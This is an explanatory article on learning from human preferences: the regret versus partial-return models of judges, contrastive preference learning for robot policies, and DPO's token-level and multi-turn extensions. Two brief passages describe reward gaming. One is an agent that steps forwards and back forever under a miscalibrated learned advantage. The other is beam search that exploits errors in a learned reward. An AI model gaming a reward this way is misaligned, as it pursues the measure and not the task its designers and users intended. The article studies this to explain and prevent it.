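They measured how well each model predicted the choices by its average loss on comparisons held out from fitting:

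| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts each loss into a geometric mean. Regret predicts people's choices better, but both models leave much of the variation unexplained. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree, so these figures may not carry over to randomly chosen pairs. In a separate test of pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more (correlation about 0.3). This is direct evidence that people consider where a segment starts and ends as well as the reward inside it.

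The researchers then learned a reward function from the human comparisons under each model, calculated the best policy for that reward function, and scored the policy with the true rewards. A random policy scores 0 and an optimal one 1, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 or more comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were almost always slightly better. With roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often.

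This test included extra data collected to help the partial-return model. With only the first 1,437 comparisons, that model always produced policies worse than random. The researchers then collected more, including pairs in which one segment ended early, to fix the problem with constants added to the reward. The regret model also did better in simulations on 100 randomly generated maps, where each model learned from labels that followed its own assumptions. This suggests that regret-based labels are more useful for learning, in addition to being closer to people's stated preferences.

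### Do judges know what good decisions look like?

A judge can only prefer optimal decisions if she can recognise them, and Knox and colleagues admit that she is less likely to do so when she has little expertise. The delivery map tested this partially, because they designed it to make bad moves easy to spot but the best move usually hard to find. Even so, the participants knew every reward and had practised the task. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot may not know whether an odd arm movement is a mistake or a sensible way round an obstacle.

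People may also care about results more than decisions. Someone could reasonably prefer the clip with the winning lottery ticket, even if buying the ticket was foolish. For such judges, Knox and colleagues suggest using the deterministic formula for regret even when chance is involved. The formula counts good and bad luck but still includes the values of the start and end states. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) calls this the *change-in-expected-return* model and examines whether researchers can change the rule that judges follow.

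In this study, participants again judged delivery vans. Some saw the partial return or regret of each segment on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities and practised using it, and a further group did the same training but then judged a different game, with a spaceship and new rewards. The last group had no such training and answered a reworded question: "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. Each experiment had a control group. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model, with the control group first:

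| Method of influence | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

When nothing was done to influence people, regret matched more of their choices than partial return did in all four experiments. But training or a visible score could make people follow partial return about as closely as regret. Rewording the question had a smaller effect for partial return and none for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the training in regret failed to transfer to the new game because calculating regret was tiring. Participants trained in regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained in partial return, although they agreed more with the rule they were taught.

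In the original training experiment, participants trained in regret also said they agreed with their rule more often than those trained in partial return, averaging 6.3 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment that displayed the scores, and the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 participants in the experiment with the reworded question. The results are therefore better evidence that judges can be influenced than of how much.

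Getting people to follow a preference model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Training people to judge by partial return made their choices much more predictable, but the rewards learned from those choices produced relatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identifiability problems of partial return.

To test directly whether people judge outcomes or decisions, the researchers also added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. Near the destination, entering a tunnel was a bad decision even if the van came out somewhere useful. The researchers asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to make them consider where the van ended up. The group's choices moved significantly towards the regret-based model, with no significant shift towards the outcome-based model. With ten people in the group, this is weak evidence that people judge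 decisions when luck is involved, but it does show that the effect of a question can be hard to predict.

### Does it matter which policy produced the segment?

Cho and colleagues object to the way CPL defines regret. The optimal advantage assumes that everything after an action will be done perfectly. They argue that regret should compare the best possible return with what the policy that produced the segment, π, would actually achieve:

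$$\text{regret}^\pi(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Suppose a robot arm grips a drawer handle, and the best possible return from there is 0.8. Gripping was the right action, so its optimal advantage is 0 and it adds nothing to CPL's regret. But if the arm's policy usually makes it let go afterwards, the expected return may be only 0.3. Cho and colleagues' definition then gives a regret of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

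*Policy-labelled preference learning* is designed for datasets that mix recordings from good and bad policies. In one example, a poor policy does best by going to one state, while the optimal policy does even better by going to another. If the data doesn't record which policy produced each result, the learner treats both as coming from optimal behaviour. It can then attribute a difference in skill to randomness in the environment and favour the wrong state. To prevent this, the method labels each segment with the policy that produced it.

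The objection is convincing when judges see how an episode turns out. It is less convincing for short clips, because someone watching an arm grip a handle for a few seconds can't see that the arm would later let go. She might guess that it would, or she might just approve of the grip. The delivery experiments don't settle this, because they didn't compare the two definitions.

### When a reward model learns the advantage

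Many systems trained on the partial-return assumption work well, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The partial-return and regret models both apply the logistic function to the difference between two sums, so a network trained to fit people's choices will learn whichever quantity they used. If they used regret, the so-called reward model learns to approximate the optimal advantage.

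Using the exact advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. A policy's total reward is therefore at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if the policy always chooses an optimal action.

The advantage can be easier to learn from than the original reward. In the grid world, the true reward is −1 for every move, so the agent has to reach the goal before it can tell which moves were good. The advantage is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away, so the agent can tell immediately. Using the advantage as the reward is a form of *reward shaping*, which means changing a reward to give more guidance while keeping the same optimal policies. In a test on 100 grid worlds, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from the approximate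 advantage than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

Using a learned advantage as a reward can go wrong because its maximum in each state may not be exactly 0. As with partial return, adding a constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length. If the network's scores are all 1.5 too high, a move towards the goal earns 1.5 and a move away earns −0.5. The agent can then gain 1 each time it steps forwards and back, so it never finishes. If the scores are too low, every loop loses reward and the agent tries to end the episode as soon as it can, which is a mistake if its task is to keep going.

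Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds. They compared a policy that used the learned advantage as a reward with one that chose the action with the highest advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the direction of the difference matched the prediction in 73 of them. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal.

One remedy is to add steps with a reward of 0 to the end of finished episodes and include them in the compared segments. These steps give the network a fixed zero point. Adding them brought the maximum advantage closer to 0, though not all the way. Subtracting the highest score in each state removes the error completely, but it could change the optimal policy if judges were actually using partial return.

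A simpler solution is to treat the network's output as an advantage from the start and choose the action with the highest score in each state. A constant error in the scores then doesn't affect the choice, and the reinforcement-learning stage is unnecessary. Finding the highest score is easy when there are only four possible moves, but for a robot arm it means searching a continuous range of motor commands. CPL avoids this search by using the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the advantage.

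## How does contrastive preference learning train a robot policy?

CPL trains a policy to give higher probability to the actions in the segments that judges preferred. It scores a segment by adding up the log-probabilities the policy gives to its recorded actions. Hejna and colleagues derive this score from the regret model, using a version of reinforcement learning in which an action's log-probability is proportional to its optimal advantage.

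### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy takes the best action in every state. If it gives every other action a probability of 0, we can't tell from the policy which of them are slightly worse and which are disastrous. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\right].$$

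The term −log π is large for actions that the policy rarely takes, and its average is the policy's *entropy*. The *temperature* α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy now gives every action some probability and gives better actions more.

We can find the exact probabilities by looking at a single state. Let Q\*(s,a) be the best expected total after action a, including later bonuses. The policy has to maximise

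$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[Q^*(s,a)-\alpha\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

This is the problem that DPO solves for a single prompt, but without a reference policy. The same algebra gives the solution and the value of the state:

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}},\qquad V^*(s)=\alpha\log\sum_b e^{Q^*(s,b)/\alpha}.$$

The denominator equals exp(V\*(s)/α), so the probability of an action is exp((Q\*−V\*)/α), or exp(A\*/α). Taking logarithms gives the identity behind CPL, which Hejna and colleagues credit to work by Brian Ziebart in 2010:

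$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s).$$

For example, suppose a gripper resting on a drawer handle has three possible actions, and α is 1:

| Action | Q\* | exp(Q\*) | Probability | A\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 1 | 2.718 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| Hold still | 0 | 1.000 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| Let go | −1 | 0.368 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The third column sums to 4.086, and the logarithm of this sum, 1.408, is the value of the state. Subtracting this value from each Q\* gives the last column, as does taking the logarithm of each probability.

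Pulling is the best action, but its advantage is −0.408 instead of the 0 it would have in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the value of the state includes the entropy bonus. With α = 0.1, the three advantages are 0, −1 and −2 to two decimal places, almost the same as under the ordinary definition. CPL therefore assumes that judges compare behaviour with a slightly random policy instead of a perfect one, but this makes little difference at low temperatures.

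### From advantages to a loss

The values of exp(A/α) in each state are probabilities, so they must add up to 1. This makes it hard to use the regret model by training a network to output advantages, fitting it to the comparisons, and then extracting a policy, because nothing forces an ordinary network's outputs to meet this condition. For a robot arm with a continuous range of motor commands, the sum becomes an integral over all possible commands, and the condition is impractical to enforce.

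A policy network meets the condition automatically, because its outputs already define a probability distribution. Hejna and colleagues therefore replace each advantage in the regret model with α log π. The score of a segment ζ becomes

$$S_\theta(\zeta)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

where t counts steps from the start of the segment. For a preferred segment ζ⁺ and a rejected segment ζ⁻, the loss is

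$$\mathcal{L}_{CPL}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(\zeta^+)-S_\theta(\zeta^-)\big)\right].$$

In a simple example, two segments have two steps each, and α and γ both equal 1. The policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the other segment 0.5 and 0.1. The segments' scores are log 0.2 = −1.61 and log 0.05 = −3.00, so the preferred segment scores 1.39 higher. The predicted probability that the judge prefers it is σ(1.39) = 0.8, and the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. With these settings, the predicted probability also equals 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), where 0.2 and 0.05 are the products of the action probabilities in each segment.

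Lowering α to 0.1 shrinks the gap to 0.139, which lowers the prediction to about 0.53 and raises the loss to 0.63. To predict 0.8 again, the policy would need the product of probabilities for the preferred segment to be about a million times that for the other segment, instead of four times. Over a 64-step segment, this requires the probabilities of the preferred actions to be only about 24% higher at each step. A low temperature therefore pushes the policy towards stronger preferences between actions, as a low β does in DPO.

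Unlike the two answers in DPO, the two segments can start in different states. The advantage already subtracts the value of each state, so no unknown term has to cancel. For example, a judge can compare a clip of the gripper approaching the drawer with a clip of it pulling the handle.

A training step has the same form as in DPO, but it changes the log-probability of every action in both segments. If γ is 1, every action in a segment receives the same weight, whether or not it influenced the judge. If a judge preferred a 64-action segment because the arm pulled the handle at step 40, the update also encourages the other 63 actions, including any mistakes. Other comparisons can correct this if the same mistakes appear in rejected segments. CPL avoids the reinforcement-learning stage, but the policy still needs many comparisons to learn which actions mattered.

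The name refers to contrastive learning, in which a network learns by distinguishing a correct example from incorrect ones. Here the preferred segment is the correct example and the rejected segment the incorrect one.

### Why the policy is always optimal for some reward

CPL avoids the constant errors that can spoil a learned reward, because the policy's probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Adding 0.5 to the log-probability of every action in a state would multiply all the probabilities by 1.65, so they would add up to 1.65 instead.

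Hejna and colleagues call an advantage function *consistent* if it is the optimal advantage for some reward function. They prove that CPL always learns a consistent one. The proof takes any policy π and defines a reward from it, r(s,a) = α log π(a|s). If another policy π′ acts in this world, its expected reward plus entropy bonus in each state is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-\alpha\log\pi'(a|s)\big]=-\alpha\,D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi).$$

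A KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible total is 0, and only π′ = π achieves it in every state. The original policy is therefore optimal for this reward. Since the value of every state is 0, the advantage of each action equals its reward, α log π(a|s).

This guarantee applies even to a network with random weights, because the proof uses only the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. A policy that moves the gripper past the handle is optimal for a reward function that gives that movement a high score. Consistency does rule out one source of error, since an unconstrained advantage network might produce scores that match no reward function. Whether the reward is the one the judge had in mind depends on the comparisons.

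### What CPL learns from unlimited comparisons

Hejna and colleagues also prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy for the judge's own reward if there are unlimited comparisons, the judge follows the regret model with the assumed random errors, and the network is flexible enough to represent that policy.

With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the policy predicts the right choice probability for every pair of segments. The gap between the two scores must then equal the true gap in regret. Now take two segments that are identical except for the last action, which is a in one and b in the other. Everything before it cancels, and so does the discount on the last step, leaving

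$$\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a|s)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(b|s)=A^*(s,a)-A^*(s,b).$$

Repeating this for every pair of last actions fixes all the gaps between the actions' log-probabilities in state s. The same constant could still be added to every log-probability in that state, but the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determines it. In the gripper example, the comparisons show that pulling is 1 better than holding still and 2 better than letting go. The probabilities must then be in the ratio 1 : 0.368 : 0.135, which makes them 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, as in the table. Hejna and colleagues' proof sums over all last actions, which is exact only when γ is 1, but comparing pairs works for any positive γ.

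The assumption about data is very strong, because it requires the judge to compare segments that end in every state and with every possible action, often enough to reveal how frequently she chooses each one. Hejna and colleagues' largest fully compared dataset for the main robot experiments had 2,500 segments, which form about 3.1 million pairs but contain only 160,000 recorded actions. Because motor commands vary continuously, two recorded segments will almost never differ in just the last action, so the network has to generalise from segments that differ throughout. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that methods that need paired trajectories cannot evaluate actions outside the dataset.

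The network itself may not be flexible enough either. In the MetaWorld experiments, the policy was a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread around one recommended action. Its log-probability, apart from a constant that cancels in the original loss, was

$$\log\pi_\theta(a|s)=-\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2,$$

where π_θ(s) is the recommended action. Such a policy can only represent advantages that fall off at the same rate in every direction from a single best action. If an arm could go round an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the policy couldn't represent both options, even with unlimited comparisons.

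### Training in practice

Hejna and colleagues first trained the policy with behaviour cloning, which raises the log-probabilities of recorded actions so that the policy imitates them. They cloned both the preferred and the rejected segments, then switched to the preference loss. When the policy's input was a numerical description of the scene, cloning accounted for the first 200,000 of the 500,000 training steps. This initial training improved performance on some tasks but reduced it on others. They suggest it helps when unfamiliar actions are especially harmful, because it keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

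For the preference stage they set α to 0.1 and γ to 1. They also gave the rejected segment's score less weight, which discourages the policy from moving away from the data. Another version of CPL includes a reference policy, as DPO does.

There are several ways to estimate regret from the trained network used to generate the preference labels. One sums α log π, using the identity behind CPL. Another subtracts the estimated value of each state from the estimated value of the action taken. A third uses a segment's rewards and the estimated values of its start and end states. These methods are equivalent in theory, but Hejna and colleagues found that they disagreed in practice. They chose the third because it usually agreed best with the others. The disagreement suggests that the identity may hold only roughly for real networks, even those that have mastered the task.

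CPL can also learn from rankings by using the same scores in the Plackett-Luce model. Suppose α and γ equal 1, and the policy's action probabilities multiply to 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01 for three segments. The predicted probability of ranking them in that order is (0.2/0.26) × (0.05/0.06), or about 0.64, where the first factor is the probability of choosing the first segment from all three and the second is the probability of choosing the second segment from the remaining two.

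When a full ranking is available, training can use every pair in a batch. A batch of 64 segments contains 2,016 pairs, and the policy has to score each segment only once. In the experiments with camera images, this slightly improved performance on some tasks. Complete rankings were easy to produce in these experiments because the labelling program gave each segment a number. A person would need about 25,000 comparisons to rank 2,500 segments, even with an efficient sorting procedure and consistent choices.

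Scoring whole segments uses a lot of memory. One training step with 96 pairs of 64-step segments involves 12,288 states and actions, and the computer has to keep intermediate results for all of them to calculate the gradient. Longer segments or larger images require more memory. CPL was still quicker to train than P-IQL, taking 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 on the same type of graphics card. It also had fewer parameters, with 2.1 million compared with P-IQL's 9.6 million.

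Another practical difficulty is that CPL requires the judge's discount factor. The segments in the two-step example differ only in their second action, so if the judge gave the second step half as much weight as the first, the predicted preference with α = 1 would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Hejna and colleagues acknowledge that people would find it hard to communicate their discount factor, and suggest that future methods could learn it.

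### Two other direct methods from 2023

An and colleagues call their method direct preference-based policy optimisation (DPPO). It scores a segment by how closely the policy would have imitated it. For each recorded state, it measures the distance between the action the policy would take and the action in the recording. It then averages these distances over the segment:

$$d(\pi,\zeta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim\pi(\cdot|s_t)}\big[\|\tilde a-a_t\|\big].$$

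The basic loss is the logistic loss with −d as the score. If the policy's average distance from the preferred segment is 0.2 and its average distance from the rejected one is 0.9, the gap is 0.7, the predicted probability of the preference is 0.67 and the loss is 0.40. DPPO assumes only that a good policy should be closer to preferred behaviour than to rejected behaviour. Because it doesn't assume that people judge by regret or by partial return, An and colleagues have no result like CPL's convergence theorem.

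Despite this, the two losses are very similar in practice. With the fixed-spread Gaussian policy, CPL's score is also a negative distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. CPL squares the distances and adds them up, while DPPO averages them without squaring. Strong results from CPL are therefore weak evidence for the regret model, because someone could arrive at almost the same loss without using the idea of regret.

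DPPO uses only 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, so it relies heavily on its preference predictor to label more pairs. At first, the predictor could rate two almost identical clips very differently. An and colleagues fixed this by training it to predict a preference close to 50% for two clips from the same recording that mostly overlap. When labelling new pairs, they rounded each prediction to a definite choice, so a 51% preference counted as much as a 99% one. They note that the method does not account for the predictor's confidence or for errors in the human labels.

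In *Beyond Reward*, Kang, Shi and colleagues (2023) introduced a different approach, offline preference-guided policy optimisation (OPPO). It is unrelated to the language-model method of the same name. They argue that reducing preferences to a single reward number at each step can lose information. OPPO instead uses an encoder network to summarise a whole trajectory as a list of numbers, z. The policy receives z and the current state, and learns to reproduce the trajectory that z describes, whether good or bad.

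The preferences train a separate vector, z\*, which stands for ideal behaviour. Training moves z\* closer to the vectors of preferred trajectories and further from those of rejected ones. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors for a pair, the loss is

$$\max\big(\|z^*-z^+\|-\|z^*-z^-\|+m,\;0\big),$$

where m is a margin. For example, with distances of 1.0 and 1.3 and a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.2. It reaches 0 once the preferred trajectory is closer by at least the margin. The preference loss also adjusts the encoder, so that the summaries reflect what judges care about. After training, engineers give the policy z\* and it acts accordingly.

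Kang and colleagues describe this as close to the regret model, because they assume that people compare each trajectory with an imagined ideal one. But OPPO doesn't calculate an advantage, and distance from z\* needn't correspond to lost reward. z\* may also describe behaviour unlike any recording, which the policy has never learned to reproduce. Kang and colleagues tested z\* on nine datasets from three simulated walking robots. On eight, the policy earned more reward with z\* than with the vector of the best recorded trajectory, though they averaged only three training runs and the results often varied widely.

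| Method | Score of a segment or trajectory | Assumes regret? | Trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | Discounted sum of α log π | Yes | Nothing in its basic form |
| DPPO | Negative average distance from the policy's actions | No | Preference predictor |
| OPPO | Negative distance from z\* | Loosely, without an advantage | Encoder and z\* |

A 2026 method by Yang and colleagues starts from reward-free representations and also uses preferences to search for a vector that controls the policy. Their vector has a more precise meaning than OPPO's because the earlier training links each vector to a reward function and an approximately optimal policy for that function. They derive the search from the partial-return model, so a direct method can have a theoretical basis without assuming that people judge by regret.

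## In what sense are the two methods the same?

DPO is a special case of CPL. The two losses are identical when CPL includes a reference policy and each comparison is between two single actions taken from the same state. In language models they also match for answers of many tokens, because writing an answer token by token leads to the same loss as choosing the whole answer at once.

### From regret to DPO in one step

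The optimal advantage of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one:

$$A^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]-V^*(s).$$

If the episode ends after one action, there is no next state, so the advantage is r(s,a) − V\*(s). Hejna and colleagues put this into the regret model for two actions, a⁺ and a⁻, taken from the same state. V\*(s) appears in both advantages and cancels:

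$$P(a^+\succ a^-)=\sigma\big(A^*(s,a^+)-A^*(s,a^-)\big)=\sigma\big(r(s,a^+)-r(s,a^-)\big).$$

This is DPO's preference model, with the prompt as the state and the answer as the action. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference policy changes CPL's identity to

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a|s)}{\pi_{ref}(a|s)},$$

and substituting this for the advantages gives the DPO loss, with α in place of β.

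The term β log Z(x), which DPO cancels because nobody can calculate it, is the value of the prompt. In the three-answer example used to derive DPO, this value is log Z, or 0.523. Answer A has a reward of 1, so its advantage is 0.477. B and C have rewards of 0, so their advantages are −0.523. These advantages are the log-ratios in the earlier table.

Basic CPL has no reference policy. In the one-step case, it is equivalent to DPO with a reference policy that gives every answer the same probability. Such a reference policy would be a poor choice for a language model, because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish and the penalty for departing from the reference would not discourage them.

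### CPL with a reference policy

Using the new identity at every step of a longer segment gives the KL-constrained version of CPL:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\sum_{\zeta^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t|s_t)}-\sum_{\zeta^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t|s_t)}\right)\right].$$

Hejna and colleagues describe this as essentially a multi-step generalisation of DPO. It assumes the judge measures regret against the best policy that stays close to the reference policy. They suggest this might suit judges who have seen only a fixed set of behaviours and don't imagine much beyond them. For example, someone who has only watched the arm pull drawers slowly might not rate a clip lower for being slow.

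In the robot experiments, the KL-constrained version of CPL used the behaviour-cloned policy as its reference. Training therefore starts with every log-ratio at 0 and a predicted probability of 0.5 for every pair, as in DPO. Basic CPL instead starts with a higher score for whichever segment the cloned policy imitates better. The labelling program calculated regret without a reference policy, so the KL-constrained version relied on a false assumption about how the labels were produced. Hejna and colleagues still found that it worked in many settings.

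### Reading DPO token by token

The one-step derivation treats an answer as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO's loss also follows from treating each token as a separate action. Their derivation relies on the fact that text generation is deterministic: the next state is always the current text with the chosen token added. For each token, the optimal policy satisfies

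$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t|s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the token's advantage. When we add up the tokens, the intermediate values cancel, as they do in the regret formula for deterministic tasks. The value after the final token is 0, which leaves

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t|s_t)}=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(x).$$

The left-hand side is β times the log-ratio of the whole answer. V\*(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare them.

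For a small example, suppose a model gives two-word advice. The first word is "rest" or "work", the second is "now" or "later", and the reference policy gives each choice a probability of 0.5. Only "rest now" earns a reward, which is 1, and β is 1. The optimal policy has these log-ratios:

| Answer | Reward | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rest now | 1 | 0.263 | 0.380 | 0.643 |
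| rest later | 0 | 0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| work now | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| work later | 0 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

Each sum is the reward minus 0.357, the value of the prompt. Although the reward comes only after the second word, the policy already favours "rest" as the first word, because the good answer is still possible after it. After "work", the second word makes no difference to the reward, so its log-ratio is 0.

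DPO could therefore learn which tokens matter from judgements of whole answers. To look for this, Rafailov and colleagues took a model trained to summarise Reddit posts and gave it two summaries of a post about a job offer. One was correct, and the other changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job to a management position. The false details stood out in the model's token log-ratios, while most other tokens kept similar scores. The result is encouraging, but it comes from selected examples, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study.

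They also tested the theory's prediction that searching for the most probable answer under a DPO policy amounts to searching for one with a high reward. They used beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. With five beams, the summaries' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, improved by 10–15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

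We can't tell from the comparisons how much reward each token received. In the example, we could give "rest" a reward of 0.4, "now" after it 0.6 and "later" after it −0.4. The totals for the four answers would stay the same, and so would the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO's log-ratios can represent any per-token reward up to this kind of rearrangement, provided both answers start from the same prompt and run to the end.

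Regret and return predict the same choices under those conditions, so comparisons between complete answers to one prompt cannot show which quantity the judges used, however many are collected. DPO's success on such data is therefore not evidence for either model of human preference.

### Why robot clips are different

Two robot clips can start in different states and stop before the task is finished. Suppose an arm earns 1 for each object it puts in a bin, and nothing can be recovered once it falls off the table:

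| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on the table at the start | 5 | 3 |
| Objects put in the bin | 2 | 1 |
| Objects knocked off the table | 2 | 0 |
| Objects on the table at the end | 1 | 2 |
| Partial return | 2 | 1 |
| Regret | 2 | 0 |

If we ignore discounting and entropy bonuses, the value of a start or end state is the number of objects on the table. The partial-return model gives a probability of 0.73 that a judge prefers clip A, while the regret model gives 0.88 for clip B. Clip B scores higher under the regret model because the clips have different start values. The reward collected plus the reward still available at the end is 3 for both clips.

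If the judge uses partial return, these values no longer cancel, so a direct method would have to estimate them. CPL avoids estimating them by assuming that the judge has already taken them into account. If she hasn't, and she prefers clip A, CPL raises the probability of every action in that clip, including those that knocked objects to the floor. The choice between regret and return therefore matters in practice for robots, although it makes no difference for single answers.

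Chance also breaks the equivalence. Suppose pulling a stuck drawer opens it half the time, and opening it earns a reward of 1. A clip of a successful pull and a clip of a failed one can contain the same action from the same state. Their log-ratios are then equal, so the policy must predict a 50% preference. A judge who uses regret would agree, because the decisions were equally good, but one who uses return would prefer the successful clip 73% of the time, which no policy can fit.

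*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) extends DPO to multi-step tasks differently, by penalising changes in how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action. Its derivation also needs deterministic transitions and a shared initial state.

CPL's theory allows for random transitions, but the MetaWorld experiments hardly test this. Hejna and colleagues made the goal visible to the policy to remove randomness from the reward, and calculated the preference labels with a formula for deterministic tasks. The experiments do test clips that start and end in different states.

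The action spaces also differ. A language model outputs a score for every possible next token, and Rafailov and colleagues show that we can interpret these scores as Q-values. They note that this interpretation doesn't generally hold for continuous actions, such as motor commands. CPL doesn't need the interpretation, because its loss uses only the log-probabilities of the recorded actions.

### The missing discount factor

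Even for language models, an answer often does not end the episode, because the user replies. Knox and colleagues argue that the two-stage method ignores this by training the chatbot to give whichever single response scores highest. In a continuing conversation, the best response maximises r(s,a) + γV\*(s′), so considering only r(s,a) amounts to setting γ to 0. Knox and colleagues call this decision unexplained and give ChatGPT and Sparrow as examples of chatbots trained this way.

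This discount factor applies between turns of a conversation. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1 between the tokens of one response. Knox and colleagues treat a whole response as one action because the user reacts only when it is complete.

For example, the chatbot could immediately give general advice to the user who is panicking about a presentation, which earns a reward of 2 and ends the conversation. Or it could ask what worries them most, for a reward of 0.5, and then give better advice worth 3. General advice is the better choice with γ = 0, but asking is better with γ = 0.9 because it is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2.

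A judge who compares only immediate rewards prefers the general advice with probability 0.82. If she judges by regret with γ = 0.9, the question has an advantage of 0 and the general advice has an advantage of −1.2, so she prefers the question with probability 0.77. The network trained on her choices learns the advantages, which already include the effect on later turns. Choosing the response with the highest score is then correct for the whole conversation, and engineers don't have to assume that γ is 0.

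The same argument works for DPO, because its log-ratio can represent a response's advantage in the whole conversation. In either case, the new interpretation leaves the training code unchanged. In the talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox hypothesises that annotators judge by regret. His evidence comes mainly from the delivery-van experiments, but people comparing chatbot responses may choose the one that looks more helpful now.

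The interpretation would affect training if judges compared several turns at once. Knox points out in the talk that with γ = 0, the discounted partial-return model gives no weight to any response after the first. A regret model still includes them all, but learning a reward function from regret is hard at this scale because estimating optimal values takes so much computation.

### Conversations and tool-using agents

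Language agents that use tools are an intermediate case between language models that give single answers and robots that act in clips. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) treats each of the agent's turns as an action. The environment responds with feedback, such as a search result, and the next state contains the earlier text, the agent's turn and this feedback. The agent therefore controls only part of the sequence, and the same action may lead to different feedback.

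*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) criticises earlier methods for treating tool messages as text written by the model. Its loss, multi-turn DPO, sums log-ratios over the model's actions only. This loss is valid only if the text so far fully determines the environment's response, which is true of a calculator but not of a human user. When the response can vary, the derivation leaves an extra term that depends on the environment's randomness, as it does for the stuck drawer.

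Some of these methods have difficulty comparing conversations of different lengths. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of history and response. This adds the same unknown constant at every turn, so the constants don't cancel when a three-turn conversation is compared with a five-turn one. The method normalises by length to remove them. *SDPO* (2025), a method for social dialogue, argues that this step has no rigorous proof, and instead compares runs of turns of equal length. The difficulty comes from the type of penalty, since the token-level derivation by Rafailov and colleagues penalises each choice separately and allows the two answers to have different lengths.

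Researchers have already applied these ideas quite widely. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) uses multi-turn DPO for models that call tools. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) reports that multi-turn preference training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.5% to 83.9%. That training was iterative, so the result doesn't show what training on a fixed dataset could achieve.

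Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, applied ordinary DPO to whole research trajectories. Their agent has 8 billion parameters and answers difficult questions by searching the web, reading pages and running code. They first fine-tuned it on 33,000 successful trajectories, then had it attempt each task several times. Another language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. They then paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 comparisons after filtering.

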